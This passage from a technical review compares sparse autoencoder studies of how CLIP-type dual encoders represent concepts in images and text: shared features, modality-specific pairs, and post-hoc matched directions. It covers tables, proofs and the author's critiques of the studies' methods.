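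They trained a standard and an aligned autoencoder on each dataset and paired the learned features with the true ones as well as possible. Matching accuracy is the average cosine similarity between the activation patterns of paired features, so a perfect score is 1.

| Image and text directions | Standard autoencoder | Aligned autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| clearly different | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| practically the same | 0.29 | 0.52 |

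When the directions differed, the new term did little harm, and the aligned autoencoder did not invent shared features. When the directions were the same, the standard autoencoder learned spurious single-modality features and the aligned one did much better. All the autoencoders explained at least 99% of the variance, so the standard one's wrong features could not be detected from its reconstruction error. Dhimoïla and colleagues count a score of 0.52 as a success, though it is far from perfect.

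The test also leaves out intermediate cosines, which are the hardest case. The artificial embeddings have two exact descriptions, one with shared features plus small single-modality remainders and one with separate image and text features. At a cosine of 0.999, the remainders almost vanish, so it is reasonable to call the shared description the true one. The split description is more reasonable at a low cosine, but neither is clearly right in between, for example at the 0.6 of the earlier dog features. If many of CLIP's concepts fall in that range, the synthetic results don't show which dictionary is right for CLIP.

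### Four measures on six models

Dhimoïla and colleagues ran their test on six dual encoders, using a million image-caption pairs from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each encoder, they trained a matching-pursuit autoencoder with and without the new term, allowing about 20 active features per embedding.

They count a feature as shared if images account for 5% to 95% of its energy. This is generous, since a feature with 19 times as much energy on images as on text still qualifies. They report that the exact threshold matters little because most features are close to 0%, 50% or 100%.

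They compare the dictionaries on four measures:

- Probing accuracy concerns the feature directions. A single-modality feature should separate images from text perfectly, and a shared one should do no better than chance. The measure averages how close the features come to these targets, weighted by energy.
- Functional alignment, written ρ, comes from the bridge matrix. It is the total bridge score of all pairs with at least one shared feature, divided by the total for pairs of two single-modality features.
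- Functional and distributional agreement (FDA) ignores which caption belongs to which image. It matches the energy of the image features to that of the text features as cheaply as possible, where matching dissimilar directions costs more. It then compares how much similarity shared and single-modality features contribute per unit of energy.
- Recall loss is the result of an intervention. It is the drop in how often the right partner ranks first among 256 candidates after the single-modality features have been deleted from every embedding.

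In the table below, each cell gives the standard autoencoder first and the aligned one second.

| Model | Squared error | Probing accuracy | ρ | FDA | Recall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.141 / 0.163 | 0.847 / 0.915 | 0.327 / 4.232 | 2.6 / 4.6 | 0.224 / 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.207 / 0.213 | 0.843 / 0.868 | 1.566 / 4.086 | 3.9 / 4.8 | 0.039 / 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.246 / 0.257 | 0.849 / 0.880 | 4.072 / 16.02 | 4.4 / 8.2 | 0.037 / 0.018 |
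| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.244 / 0.253 | 0.845 / 0.873 | 8.737 / 16.58 | 9.8 / 16.5 | 0.001 / 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.212 / 0.214 | 0.897 / 0.899 | 1.370 / 2.182 | 8.8 / 35.0 | 0.023 / 0.006 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.115 / 0.115 | 0.886 / 0.903 | 0.713 / 1.475 | 8.2 / 18.2 | 0.007 / −0.006 |

The aligned dictionary does better on all four measures in every model. Dhimoïla and colleagues write that ρ rises by more than an order of magnitude across models, but in their results it does so only for CLIP ViT-B/32, where it rises by a factor of 13. In the other five models, the factor is between 1.6 and 4. The link is also not "almost entirely" due to shared features on this measure, since a ρ of 1.475 for SigLIP 2 means that pairs of single-modality features still account for 40% of the total bridge score.

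There is also reason to distrust ρ itself. Its formula uses plain co-activation, although Dhimoïla and colleagues call it a covariance, so features active on nearly every image or every caption can change ρ without affecting the matching margin. Recall loss avoids this problem because it tests the matching directly.

### What the ablation shows

Five of the six models lose at most 0.021 of recall without their single-modality features. The exception is CLIP ViT-B/32, whose recall falls from 0.88 to 0.76. This doubles the number of errors, so single-modality features in its aligned dictionary still contain information needed for matching. The result for SigLIP 2 is hard to interpret because its recall on this dataset was only 0.31 before the ablation.

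Single-modality features are dispensable even without the aligned loss. Removing them from the standard autoencoder lowers performance by at most 0.039 in the same five models. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the drop is about 0.05 with plain TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. This is smaller than the drop with the aligned dictionary, though the plain ones also reconstruct the embeddings less accurately.

Dhimoïla and colleagues acknowledge that they measured all this on reconstructions, not on the original embeddings. On LAION, CLIP ViT-B/32 has a recall of 0.97 with its original embeddings and 0.88 with the reconstructions, even with no features deleted. The difference is larger on COCO, which the autoencoders had not seen in training. Reconstruction alone lowers the six models' recall on COCO by 13 to 18 percentage points, and deleting the single-modality features lowers it by another 3 to 10. The part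 of the embeddings that the dictionary missed might include shared features, bridges or something else that helps with matching.

Even a perfect ablation result would be compatible with the first view. Image and text features with a cosine of 0.6, like those for dogs in the earlier example, can each be rewritten as a shared direction plus a remainder found only in its own modality. If the remainders are at right angles to everything in the other modality, deleting them leaves the dot product of the picture and its caption at 0.6. A model that links images and text through pairs therefore also has shared directions that are enough to match them. The ablation shows that such directions exist and are nearly sufficient in most of the models, but it doesn't show that they are the units the models use.

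The reconstruction errors may be a better clue. With the same number of active features, the aligned dictionary's error is 16% higher for CLIP ViT-B/32 and at most 5% higher for the others. If every shared concept also needed a separate remainder for each modality, these remainders would take up many of the 20 active features, and the error would probably increase more. The small increases suggest that many concepts have nearly the same direction in images and text. Another possibility is that the new term, at its low weight, left many split features unchanged.

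### Why the modality gap closes

Deleting the single-modality features also brings the image and text embeddings closer together. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the distance between the average reconstructed image embedding and the average reconstructed text embedding falls from 0.72 to 0.04.

Most of this is due to the few high-energy features that act as biases of their modality. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the ones for text point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine above 0.9, and are never active together. Nearly every caption activates one of them, so as a group they add about the same vector to every caption. A similar group does the same for images. Deleting both groups removes most of the constant offset between images and text.

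As in the contrastive loss, an offset shared by every caption doesn't affect which caption ranks first. Two captions swap order only if the image-only part of a photograph favours the wrong caption by more than the content favours the right one. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that image-only and text-only directions are almost at right angles in practice, so such swaps should be rare.

You can remove a constant offset without an autoencoder by subtracting the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding. This almost completely closes the distance between the averages. It also gives better recall than deleting features, at 0.90 compared with 0.76 for CLIP ViT-B/32, though the advantage is at most 0.03 for the other five models. However, a classifier that uses only an embedding's distance to its tenth-nearest image still identifies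 the modality with 99% accuracy after the subtraction, compared with 63% after the deletion. So the gap also includes smaller features that vary from one input to the next, such as signs of bad cropping in images or lists of names in captions. The deletion leaves some of the gap in place too, since 63% is above the 50% expected by chance.

The shared features are also useful for editing image embeddings. Dhimoïla and colleagues add the embedding of "is not red but blue" to that of a ruby image and search for the resulting image, which should be a sapphire. Ordinary addition also brings in text-only features, and the sum resembles neither a real image nor a real caption. A similar classifier distinguishes such sums from real image embeddings with 86% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model. Adding only the text's shared features lowers the accuracy to between 61% and 77%, and improves search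 results on a fashion dataset by less than two percentage points. This is evidence that content from the text can move into an image embedding through shared features alone.

### A proof that a shared dictionary always exists

Kaushik and colleagues argue for shared features with a theorem. Suppose n matching image-text pairs have embeddings of length one, and the similarity within every pair is above some positive number c. Suppose also that a split dictionary of p features reconstructs each embedding exactly, using at most K active features with non-negative strengths. Then another dictionary exists, with p + n features and at most K + 1 active at once, in which the codes of every matching pair overlap.

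As shown earlier, a split dictionary of aligned embeddings must contain bridges, and the proof uses them to build the new dictionary. For example, if the image and text features for "dog" have a cosine of 0.6, the text direction equals 0.6 times the image direction plus 0.8 times a remainder at right angles to it. With the remainder added to the dictionary, a caption that had "text dog" at strength 1 can instead have "image dog" at 0.6 and the remainder at 0.8. The picture keeps its old code, so the picture and caption now both activate "image dog". Repeating this for each pair adds at most n features.

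This shows that the embeddings can be described without a split dictionary, but not that the model uses shared features, because the proof works for any vectors that meet the conditions, whatever network produced them. The new dictionary may also describe the data poorly. For 100,000 pairs and 8,192 original features, the theorem allows up to 108,192 features, which is more than one per pair. The overlap between the codes may be tiny too, since the proof guarantees a dot product of only c/1024 if each embedding has 32 equally strong features.

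One can also split shared features by copying each one and using one copy for images and the other for text. This requires only a larger dictionary. The reconstructions and the number of active features stay the same, but the image and text codes no longer overlap. If an autoencoder has spare features and its training doesn't reward sharing, little therefore prevents it from learning such copies, which may be why the standard autoencoder failed in the synthetic test.

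### Group-sparse autoencoders

To obtain shared features in practice, Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse loss to the reconstruction error. For an image code z and the code w of its caption, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{gs}(z, w) = \sum_{i=1}^{p}\sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

If the picture activates one feature at strength 1 and the caption activates a different one at strength 1, the loss is 2. If both activate the same feature at strength 1, the loss is lower, at √2, or about 1.41. The full method also hides a random set of features during training, 20% at a time for CLIP. It hides the same set for the picture and its caption, so both can use only the same remaining features.

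They tested the codes with zero-shot classification, in which a model assigns an image to the class whose text description is most similar to it. They measured similarity between sparse codes instead of embeddings. The figures are CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracies on three standard image collections.

| Representation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK codes | 0.657 | 0.277 | 0.178 |
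| TopK codes | 0.657 | 0.418 | 0.303 |
| group-sparse codes | 0.808 | 0.526 | 0.354 |
| group-sparse codes with masking | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.373 |
| original embeddings | 0.916 | 0.687 | 0.686 |

This test counts only shared features, because the dot product of two codes ignores any similarity between different feature directions. Bridges therefore contribute nothing, and a perfectly split dictionary would fail completely. The TopK dictionary still gets 30% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so it is not perfectly split. The group-sparse codes do better, but their loss partly trains them to, and they keep only a little over half of the original accuracy on ImageNet. With SigLIP 2, ImageNet accuracy rises less, from 0.451 to 0.481, and CIFAR-10 accuracy falls slightly.

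The loss also increases the number of features active in both modalities. For SigLIP 2, it raises the number from 3,206 to 6,584 of 12,288, or to 6,972 when combined with masking. But a feature counts as shared if it is active for just one image and one caption among 10,000 test pairs. By this loose standard, 5,364 of the 8,192 features in a standard CLIP dictionary trained on COCO were already shared.

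Shared features are easier to name, at least in the one case that Kaushik and colleagues present. They trained a classifier to detect blonde hair in photographs and identified the features that contributed most to it. They labelled each feature with the word or phrase whose CLIP embedding was closest to the feature's direction. The standard dictionary produced labels such as "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". Most of the labels from the group-sparse dictionary were about blonde women, which suggests that the classifier relies partly on gender. Because this method compares features with text, it can easily give an image-only feature a bad label.

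### Is the sharing found or imposed?

A loss that rewards shared features will tend to produce them, so their number alone is weak evidence about the model. The methods differ a good deal in how much they reward sharing. The losses of Dhimoïla and colleagues and Kaushik and colleagues encourage it, but an autoencoder can still keep a feature for one modality if that improves the reconstruction enough. The third view begins with how much such losses must reduce accuracy when a concept has different directions in images and text.

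*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces the networks to share features. It trains one autoencoder on activations from CLIP's image network, CLIP's text network and DINO, a vision model. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same list of features. For each image and its caption, the method adds up each feature's three scores and keeps the k features with the highest totals. If a feature scores 5 for the image and 0.1 for the caption, these add 5.1 to its total, which may be enough to activate it for both, even though the caption's score alone would not have been.

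Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report that 84.4% of the features are active in all three networks and none in only one or two. The absence of features active in only one or two networks mostly reflects the selection rule. When each network chose its own features, 48.8% were active in only two of the three, even though training still required each network's code to help reconstruct the others' activations. SPARC is useful for comparing models, but it can't show that CLIP links images and text through shared features, because it also finds common features for DINO and CLIP's text network. Each network also has its own decoder, so a "shared" feature can have a different direction in each, and the networks share only its position in the list.

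VL-SAE is closer to SPARC than to the methods with softer losses. It has one encoder for both modalities and a separate decoder for each, and its training pushes images and texts with similar meanings to activate the same features.

The training method in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) does the least to force images and text to share features. The structured sparse autoencoder, trained on the generative model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, uses one dictionary for image and text tokens, but no part of the loss compares an image with its caption. The extra loss terms apply only to image patches. The method groups neighbouring patches that attend to each other into regions. It then encourages each feature to stay within one region, and encourages the patches in a region to activate the same few features. At layer 15, the average overlap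 between a feature's active patches and the best-fitting region rose from 0.516 to 0.594.

Any improvement in the match between images and text is therefore a side effect, which makes it more interesting as evidence, but the improvement is small. Liao and colleagues had one model describe the image regions that activate each feature, and a language model then judged whether these descriptions agreed with the text that activates the same feature. At layer 5, the share of features judged consistent rose by 4.3%. Because the judgement relies on the models' written summaries, it can show that a feature is active on similar content in images and text, but not that Qwen uses the feature to connect them.

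## Third view: the same concept has different directions in images and text

A dictionary shared by images and text gives each feature one direction, so a shared "baseball" feature needs a direction that describes baseball well in both photographs and captions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that often no single direction can do this. In their account, a dual encoder represents a concept along clearly different directions in images and text, though the two are close enough for matching to work. They call this mismatch cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

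### One code, two sets of directions

Their model of a matching pair has an image embedding x and a text embedding y:

$$x = \Phi z = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \Psi z = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

The code z lists the strength of each concept, and the picture and its caption have the same code. Column $\phi_i$ of Φ is the direction of concept i in images, and column $\psi_i$ of Ψ is its direction in text. All directions have length one.

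If the directions of different concepts are at right angles, each concept adds its squared strength times $\phi_i \cdot \psi_i$ to the similarity of the pair. With the code "dog 0.9, ball 0.5" and a cosine of 0.6 for both concepts, the similarity is 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6, or about 0.64. As in the first view, pairs of features link images and text, but the pairing is stricter because each image feature has exactly one text partner and both have the same strength. If Φ and Ψ are equal, the model reduces to shared features.

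### Measuring the distance

The true directions are unknown, so Lee and colleagues estimated them by training one sparse autoencoder on COCO's image embeddings and another on its text embeddings. Each autoencoder has 8,192 features, 8 of which are active for each input. The training does not encourage the two sets of learned directions to be similar or different.

To find features that represent the same concept, they computed the correlation of every image feature with every text feature over matching pairs:

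$$c_{ij} = \text{Corr}\big(\tilde z_i(x),\, \tilde z_j(y)\big)$$

Here $\tilde z_i(x)$ is the strength of image feature i on the picture, and $\tilde z_j(y)$ is the strength of text feature j on the caption. Each entry of the correlation matrix C is the covariance of these two strengths divided by the product of their standard deviations, which removes the effect of how common a concept is. Two features that are active at strength 1 on exactly the same pairs have a correlation of 1, whether those pairs make up half of the dataset or one in 10,000. Unlike the bridge matrix, C contains no information about directions, so one can check separately whether correlated features also point the same way.

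Lee and colleagues measured the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, between features in CLIP, SigLIP 2 and two other CLIP-type models, MetaCLIP and OpenCLIP. They grouped all pairs of features by correlation. The distances shrink as the correlation rises, but they do not gather near zero, even among pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8. Larger versions of the four models show the same pattern. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball have a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, which is a cosine of 0.58 or an angle of about 55 degrees. A pair for policemen has a distance of 0.50.

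Some of this distance may come from the dictionaries themselves, because sparse autoencoders often learn quite different dictionaries from different random starts, as Dhimoïla and colleagues point out. Matched features from two autoencoders trained on the same image embeddings would therefore also be some distance apart, and that distance is the natural baseline for comparing images with text. Lee and colleagues do not report this baseline.

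The two dictionaries may also divide up a subject differently. Suppose the image dictionary has separate features for batters and fielders, which are equally common and have directions at right angles, while the text dictionary has one baseball feature whose direction lies midway between them. The text feature then has a cosine of 0.71 with each image feature, so the distance is 0.29, even though no concept has two directions. Its correlation with each is also about 0.71, because each image feature is active on only half of the baseball pairs. With k such image features, both numbers are about 1/√k, so a correlation of 0.67 would correspond to a distance of 0.33, which is much of the 0.42 for baseball. But a correlation of 0.8 would correspond to a distance of only 0.2, and Lee and colleagues treat a distance of 0.5 as typical of what they observed. Differences in how the dictionaries divide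 subjects therefore probably explain only part of the distance.

### Why reconstruction splits the concept

If the directions do differ, training an autoencoder on both modalities favors splitting the concept into separate image and text features. Lee and colleagues prove this for a simplified autoencoder that allows one active feature per input, has no offset, and uses the same weights to encode and decode. Their proof also takes the limit where concepts become very rare, so that nearly every input containing a concept contains only one.

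A picture of baseball and nothing else then has the embedding zφ, and its caption has zψ. A dictionary column equal to φ reconstructs the picture exactly, and one equal to ψ reconstructs the caption exactly, but no single column can do both. With n concepts and at least 2n features, the best dictionary therefore contains every image direction and every text direction as separate columns (Corollary 1). The reconstruction loss alone produces this modality split.

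Spare features or a high activation cut-off can also cause a dictionary to split a concept into separate image and text features. A split is therefore not evidence that the directions differ, so this view relies heavily on the distance measurements.

A smaller dictionary has to merge some directions, and autoencoders often end up smaller than planned because some of their features are never active. Lee and colleagues show that the best choice of which directions to merge then depends on their angles and strengths, not on their meaning. If two equally strong directions with cosine ρ share a column, the total energy lost is 1 − ρ. Suppose the directions for photographs of poodles and photographs of terriers have a cosine of 0.8, while those for photographs of poodles and captions about poodles have a cosine of 0.58. Merging the two breeds loses 0.2 and merging the poodle photographs with their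 captions loses 0.42, so the dictionary would lose the difference between the breeds first.

### What it costs to merge two directions

Iso-Energy and group-sparse training add a loss term that is lower when a picture and its caption activate the same features. Lee and colleagues consider a single concept with two directions, φ and ψ, one for images and one for text, whose cosine similarity is ρ. They work out when such a loss term, with weight λ, makes it worthwhile to merge the two directions into one feature.

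The baseball pair, with ρ = 0.58, shows how this works for Iso-Energy training. The best shared direction lies midway between φ and ψ. Its cosine with each of them is √((1 + 0.58)/2), or 0.889. It therefore captures 0.889² = 79% of the feature's energy and loses 21% in each modality, 42% in total. In return, the picture and the caption now activate the same feature, each at 0.889 times the original strength. The alignment term is λ times the product of the two strengths, so it lowers the loss by 0.79λ in the same units. Merging pays if 0.79λ is more than 0.42, which means a λ above 0.53. In general the threshold is

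$$\lambda^\star = \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

Below it, the best dictionary keeps φ and ψ apart as if the term were not there. Above it, the two merge completely.

The group-sparse loss has a similar threshold. If the concept always has strength 1, the penalty is 2λ for two separate features and √(1 + ρ) λ for one shared feature, or 1.26λ for baseball. Merging reduces the penalty by 0.74λ and lowers the total loss once λ exceeds 0.57. But the penalty applies to every active feature, so when λ exceeds 1.26, the total loss is lowest with the concept switched off in both modalities. The table applies the formulas to three cosines.

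| Cosine | Energy lost in each modality | Iso-Energy merges above | Group-sparse merges above | Group-sparse switches off above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 35% | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.14 |
| 0.58 | 21% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| 0.90 | 5% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.38 |

These thresholds don't apply directly to the published methods. Lee and colleagues multiply the raw strengths, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues first rescale each code to length one and use a weight near 10⁻⁴.

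The proofs also allow only one active feature per input. If a second were allowed, the dictionary could keep the shared direction and use the second feature, at a strength of 0.458, to restore the lost 21%. Images and captions would need separate remainder features, pointing in opposite directions. The reconstruction would then be exact, but each concept would need an extra active feature. The trade-off is therefore among accuracy, sparsity and sharing.

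Synthetic embeddings with known directions behaved as the formulas predict. At a distance of 0.5, a larger Iso-Energy weight made the codes of matching pairs more similar but recovered the true directions less well. A large enough group-sparse weight made both worse. When Lee and colleagues set the distance to zero, a single shared autoencoder did better than two separate ones with half as many features each, because one column could serve both modalities.

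On real CLIP embeddings, the increase in error from aligning images and text depends on the method. Lee and colleagues trained dictionaries with 32 active features on 2.8 million captioned web images. A shared autoencoder had a squared error of 0.090. Adding the group-sparse loss raised it to 0.105, while the Iso-Energy loss raised it only to 0.091. The small increases in error described under the second view could mean either that the image and text directions are nearly equal or that the alignment term is too weak to merge anything. A weak term fits the Iso-Energy result, because its image and caption codes were no better for retrieval than those of the plain shared autoencoder.

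### Matching features after training

Lee and colleagues avoid the trade-off by keeping the two autoencoders separate and matching their features afterwards. They look for the one-to-one assignment of text features to image features with the highest total correlation:

$$\hat P \in \arg\max_{P}\; \text{tr}(CP)$$

P ranges over all permutations (reorderings) of the text features, and the trace adds up the correlations between features that end up with the same number. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems from 1955, finds the best reordering without trying them all. Reordering only renumbers the text features, so their directions and the reconstruction error don't change.

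Pairing features to get the highest total correlation can separate a feature from the one it correlates with most. In this invented example, the strongest single correlation is between the image feature for a baseball game and the text feature "baseball".

| Image feature | Text "baseball" | Text "bat" |
|---|---|---|
| baseball game | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| player swinging | 0.62 | 0.20 |

Pairing those two leaves the other pair with 0.20, for a total of 0.87. The algorithm chooses the other assignment, which totals 1.22, and matches the baseball game with "bat". Papadimitriou and colleagues found many-to-many links, but one-to-one matching keeps only one link per feature and assigns the remaining image features to other text features. Even an image feature for bad cropping may get a text partner, though no caption describes the cropping.

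Researchers can also train the two dictionaries together without forcing them to share directions. Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, give each model or modality its own encoder and decoder and add losses that couple them. One loss makes the codes of matching inputs agree. Another, for translation, encodes an input with one autoencoder, decodes the code with the other's dictionary, and compares the result with the matching embedding. The design has the form x = Φz, y = Ψz. All four researchers who proposed Iso-Energy training also worked on this paper.

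Their main results come from pairs of vision models, so they give little direct evidence about images and text, but they show that alignment can lower a dictionary's quality for more than one reason. Without any coupling, the dictionaries scored 0.913 on a combined measure of quality. Adding the loss on agreement between codes lowered the score to 0.576, even though no two directions had to share a column. The best mix used matching pairs for only one input in 1,000 and, for the rest, compared only the overall distributions of codes and embeddings. It scored 0.893 on quality and also had the highest agreement between codes. The experiments also separated translation from agreement between codes, which the equations of Lee and colleagues combine. The translation loss alone gave good translation (0.728) but little agreement between codes (0.217), so one model's code can predict the other model's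 embedding even when their codes differ.

### Steering images with matched features

If the matching is right, a feature that researchers identify from captions should lead them to a direction that works on photographs. Lee and colleagues tested this with the 80 object categories of COCO. For each category, such as "umbrella", they compared captions that mention the object with random captions that do not, and picked the text feature whose mean strength rose the most. They then added the direction of its matched image feature to the embeddings of 100 test images without the object, and ranked all the test images by their similarity to each changed embedding. If the direction works, images with umbrellas should rank at the top.

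Post-hoc matching ranked images of the target object higher overall than methods that align features during training did, and the first such image appeared earlier in its rankings. The labels came only from captions, so this success on photographs is evidence that many of the matches are right.

However, some of the advantage may arise simply because post-hoc matching replaces a text direction with one learned from photographs. In a split dictionary that covers both modalities, the feature found from captions has a text direction, so adding it to a photograph's embedding moves the embedding towards the region where captions lie. Choosing the image feature directly from labelled photographs would show how much the matching step loses. The intervention also acts on the finished embedding, so it shows that the direction affects image search but not how CLIP's encoders produce it.

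### When a caption leaves something out

The theory assumes that concepts occur independently and that a picture and its caption have the same code. Neither assumption holds for ordinary captions. Bats, gloves and baseball fields appear together, and a photograph of a dog on a lawn may have only the caption "a dog". Lee and colleagues acknowledge that matching by correlation may be less accurate when pairs are noisy or only loosely related.

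When captions omit a concept that the pictures show, the correlation between its image and text features falls, even if both dictionaries are perfect. If captions mention a rare concept for a fraction q of the pictures that show it, and never for other pictures, the correlation is about √q. A correlation of 0.8 requires captions to mention the concept for at least 64% of the pictures that show it. Things that people see but seldom write about will be missing from the high-correlation groups, so the measured distances provide little information about them.

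When captions omit objects and different objects often appear together, it can be impossible to tell from a single correlation which text feature matches an image feature. Suppose grass appears in 20% of pictures and captions mention it in a tenth of those, which is 2% of all pairs. Cows appear in another 2%, always on grass, and captions always mention them. The image feature for grass then has a correlation of 0.29 with both the text feature for grass and the text feature for cows. One-to-one matching may still pair the grass features correctly, because the text feature for cows correlates more strongly with the image feature for cows.

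The split result still holds when captions omit a concept, because exact reconstruction still requires a separate column for each direction. The merging threshold changes, because the alignment term favors a shared column only when the caption mentions the concept. If half of the baseball pictures have captions that mention baseball, the same calculation gives an Iso-Energy threshold of about 0.71 for the baseball pair, up from 0.53.

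Lee and colleagues prove that if matching embeddings have an average cosine below 1, at least one concept must have different directions in images and text. Otherwise Φ and Ψ would be equal, and a picture and its caption would have identical embeddings. This proof depends entirely on the common code. Without it, the cosine can be below 1 even if every concept has the same direction in images and text. For example, if a photograph shows a dog and grass at equal strength, the caption mentions only the dog, and the two concepts' directions are at right angles, the cosine is 0.71. A constant offset between image and text embeddings would also lower the cosine. The modality gap is therefore not independent evidence for this view, which rests on the measured distances between matched features.

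## Do the features belong to the model or to the dictionary?

The three views so far all concern the output embeddings of dual encoders, and each study includes CLIP. Papadimitriou and colleagues find pairs of single-modality features, Dhimoïla and colleagues find shared features, and Lee and colleagues find concepts with one direction for images and another for text. Since they study the same kind of data, much of the disagreement must come from their dictionaries. A feature that appears in only one type of dictionary may reflect the autoencoder more than CLIP.

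### Many dictionaries fit the same embeddings

Let the rows of Z be the codes of all the embeddings and the rows of D the feature directions, so that the reconstruction is ZD. For any invertible matrix M,

$$ZD = (ZM)(M^{-1}D)$$

The right-hand side is the same reconstruction with different codes and directions, so infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct equally well. Requiring sparse codes rules out most of them, because ZM usually has few zeros, but several very different dictionaries can remain.

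Sparsity can also influence which features a dictionary contains. Papadimitriou and colleagues give "two women" as an example of a feature with high energy. Suppose CLIP represents a picture of two women as the sum of a direction for "two" and a direction for "women". A dictionary could contain those two features or a single "two women" feature whose direction lies between them. Both options reconstruct that representation exactly, but the second uses one active feature instead of two. A tight limit on active features can therefore lead an autoencoder to learn the combination, whether or not CLIP treats it as a unit.

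Dhimoïla and colleagues trace the problem to independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering hidden causes from mixed signals. Mathematicians have proved that the non-linear version has no unique solution without extra assumptions. Iso-Energy is meant to be such an assumption.

In their synthetic data, the choice between separate and shared directions can depend heavily on the limit on active features. Each artificial embedding has 20 active features when described with separate image and text directions, but needs 39 with shared directions, because 19 shared features each need another feature for the remainder specific to the modality. When the cosine between matching image and text directions is 0.999, an autoencoder can drop all 19 remainders with almost no increase in reconstruction error. It can't do this at lower cosines, so a limit of 20 favours separate directions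 even if shared ones are closer to how the model works.

### Retraining with a different seed

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If two seeds lead to different features, at least some of those features are accidents of training. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the seed. To compare two dictionaries, they paired the features one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible, and then took the average similarity:

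$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{P}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i \cdot d'_{P(i)}$$

Here c is the number of features and P ranges over all possible pairings. Two dictionaries that differ only in the order of their features score 1.

The average score was 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but 0.92 over the 512 features with the most energy in each run, which hold about 99% of the total energy. So the other 3,584 features hardly recur. If they are paired only with each other, their average score can be at most about 0.05, since anything higher would have pushed the overall score above 0.16.

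Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that high-energy features such as "red" are reliable and that low-energy ones such as "yaks" may be meaningful but need caution. This matters for the bridge matrix because readable links between specific subjects are the most likely to involve low-energy features. The researchers don't report the energy of the banana features in their best-known example. If it is low, another run might divide up the fruit differently and produce other links. The problem also arises outside vision-language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), whom Papadimitriou and colleagues cite, state it in their title, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*.

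High stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five runs used the same selection rule. If BatchTopK's high cut-off turns a nearly neutral direction into a text-only feature, it will tend to do so with any seed. Dhimoïla and colleagues warn that a stable dictionary need not represent the true concepts, and their comparison of autoencoder types on CLIP ViT-B/32 supports this warning. In the table, ReLU is the older type that keeps every positive score and penalises total strength, and JumpReLU keeps scores above a learned cut-off. A stable dictionary has a low distance between seeds. As before, ρ is the total bridge score of pairs with at least one shared feature, divided by that of pairs with none.

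| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Distance between seeds | ρ, smaller dictionary | ρ, larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.69 | 0.067 | 0.46 | 1.71 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| TopK | 0.78 | 0.31 | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| matching pursuit | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| aligned matching pursuit | 0.84 | 0.22 | 4.23 | 2.69 |

The first two columns of numbers are for the smaller dictionaries, which have 8 features per embedding dimension and about 20 active at a time. The larger ones have 64 per dimension and about 50 active.

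The most stable type, ReLU, is also the least accurate. The alignment term makes matching pursuit less stable, raising the distance from 0.15 to 0.22 in the smaller dictionary and from 0.26 to 0.32 in the larger one. This conflicts with one aim of Dhimoïla and colleagues, who introduced the Iso-Energy assumption partly to guide training towards more stable solutions.

The ρ columns bear directly on the dispute over what carries the link. In the smaller dictionaries, ρ runs from 0.33 to 4.23 on the same model. Someone using plain matching pursuit would conclude that pairs of single-modality features account for most of the bridge score, and someone using TopK would conclude the opposite. In the larger dictionaries every type comes out above 1. The highest value belongs to BatchTopK, the rule that Papadimitriou and colleagues used when they argued for single-modality pairs. (The number of active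 features rose along with the size, so either change could be responsible.)

The measures are also inconsistent with one another. Deleting the single-modality features lowers recall by 0.089 in the larger BatchTopK dictionary but by only 0.024 in the larger TopK dictionary, despite its lower ρ. I would not conclude much about CLIP from any single value of ρ.

### Changing the data, and removing the training

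The autoencoder's training data can shape a dictionary too. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested seven mixtures of image and text embeddings, ranging from five images per text to five texts per image. More images led to more image features, so the number of features per modality partly reflects the mixture. But the high-energy features stayed in roughly the same places on a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, which the researchers take to mean that these features don't simply reflect the data.

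The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from seeds because it relies on comparing UMAP maps by eye, and UMAP distorts distances when it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. Computing the stability score between mixtures would have given a quantitative comparison. The mixtures also varied only in their proportions of images and text, and all the data came from COCO. A dictionary trained on product listings or medical scans might have quite different high-energy features.

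A stricter control is to train the autoencoder on the outputs of an encoder with random weights. Such an encoder has learned nothing, so any readable features in the dictionary must come from the data and the autoencoder. This control would also separate the two halves of the bridge score. Some image and text features could still be active together because photographs and captions come in matching pairs, but there would be no learned reason for their directions to agree. None of the three papers reports this control.

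Without it, it is hard to know what to conclude from features that make sense to people. Lee and colleagues report that their separate dictionaries have higher monosemanticity scores than the alternatives, meaning that the inputs that activate a feature are more similar to one another. They measure this similarity with another model, MetaCLIP. A dictionary could score highly by grouping similar inputs together even if CLIP made no use of that grouping.

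### Four methods on the same embeddings

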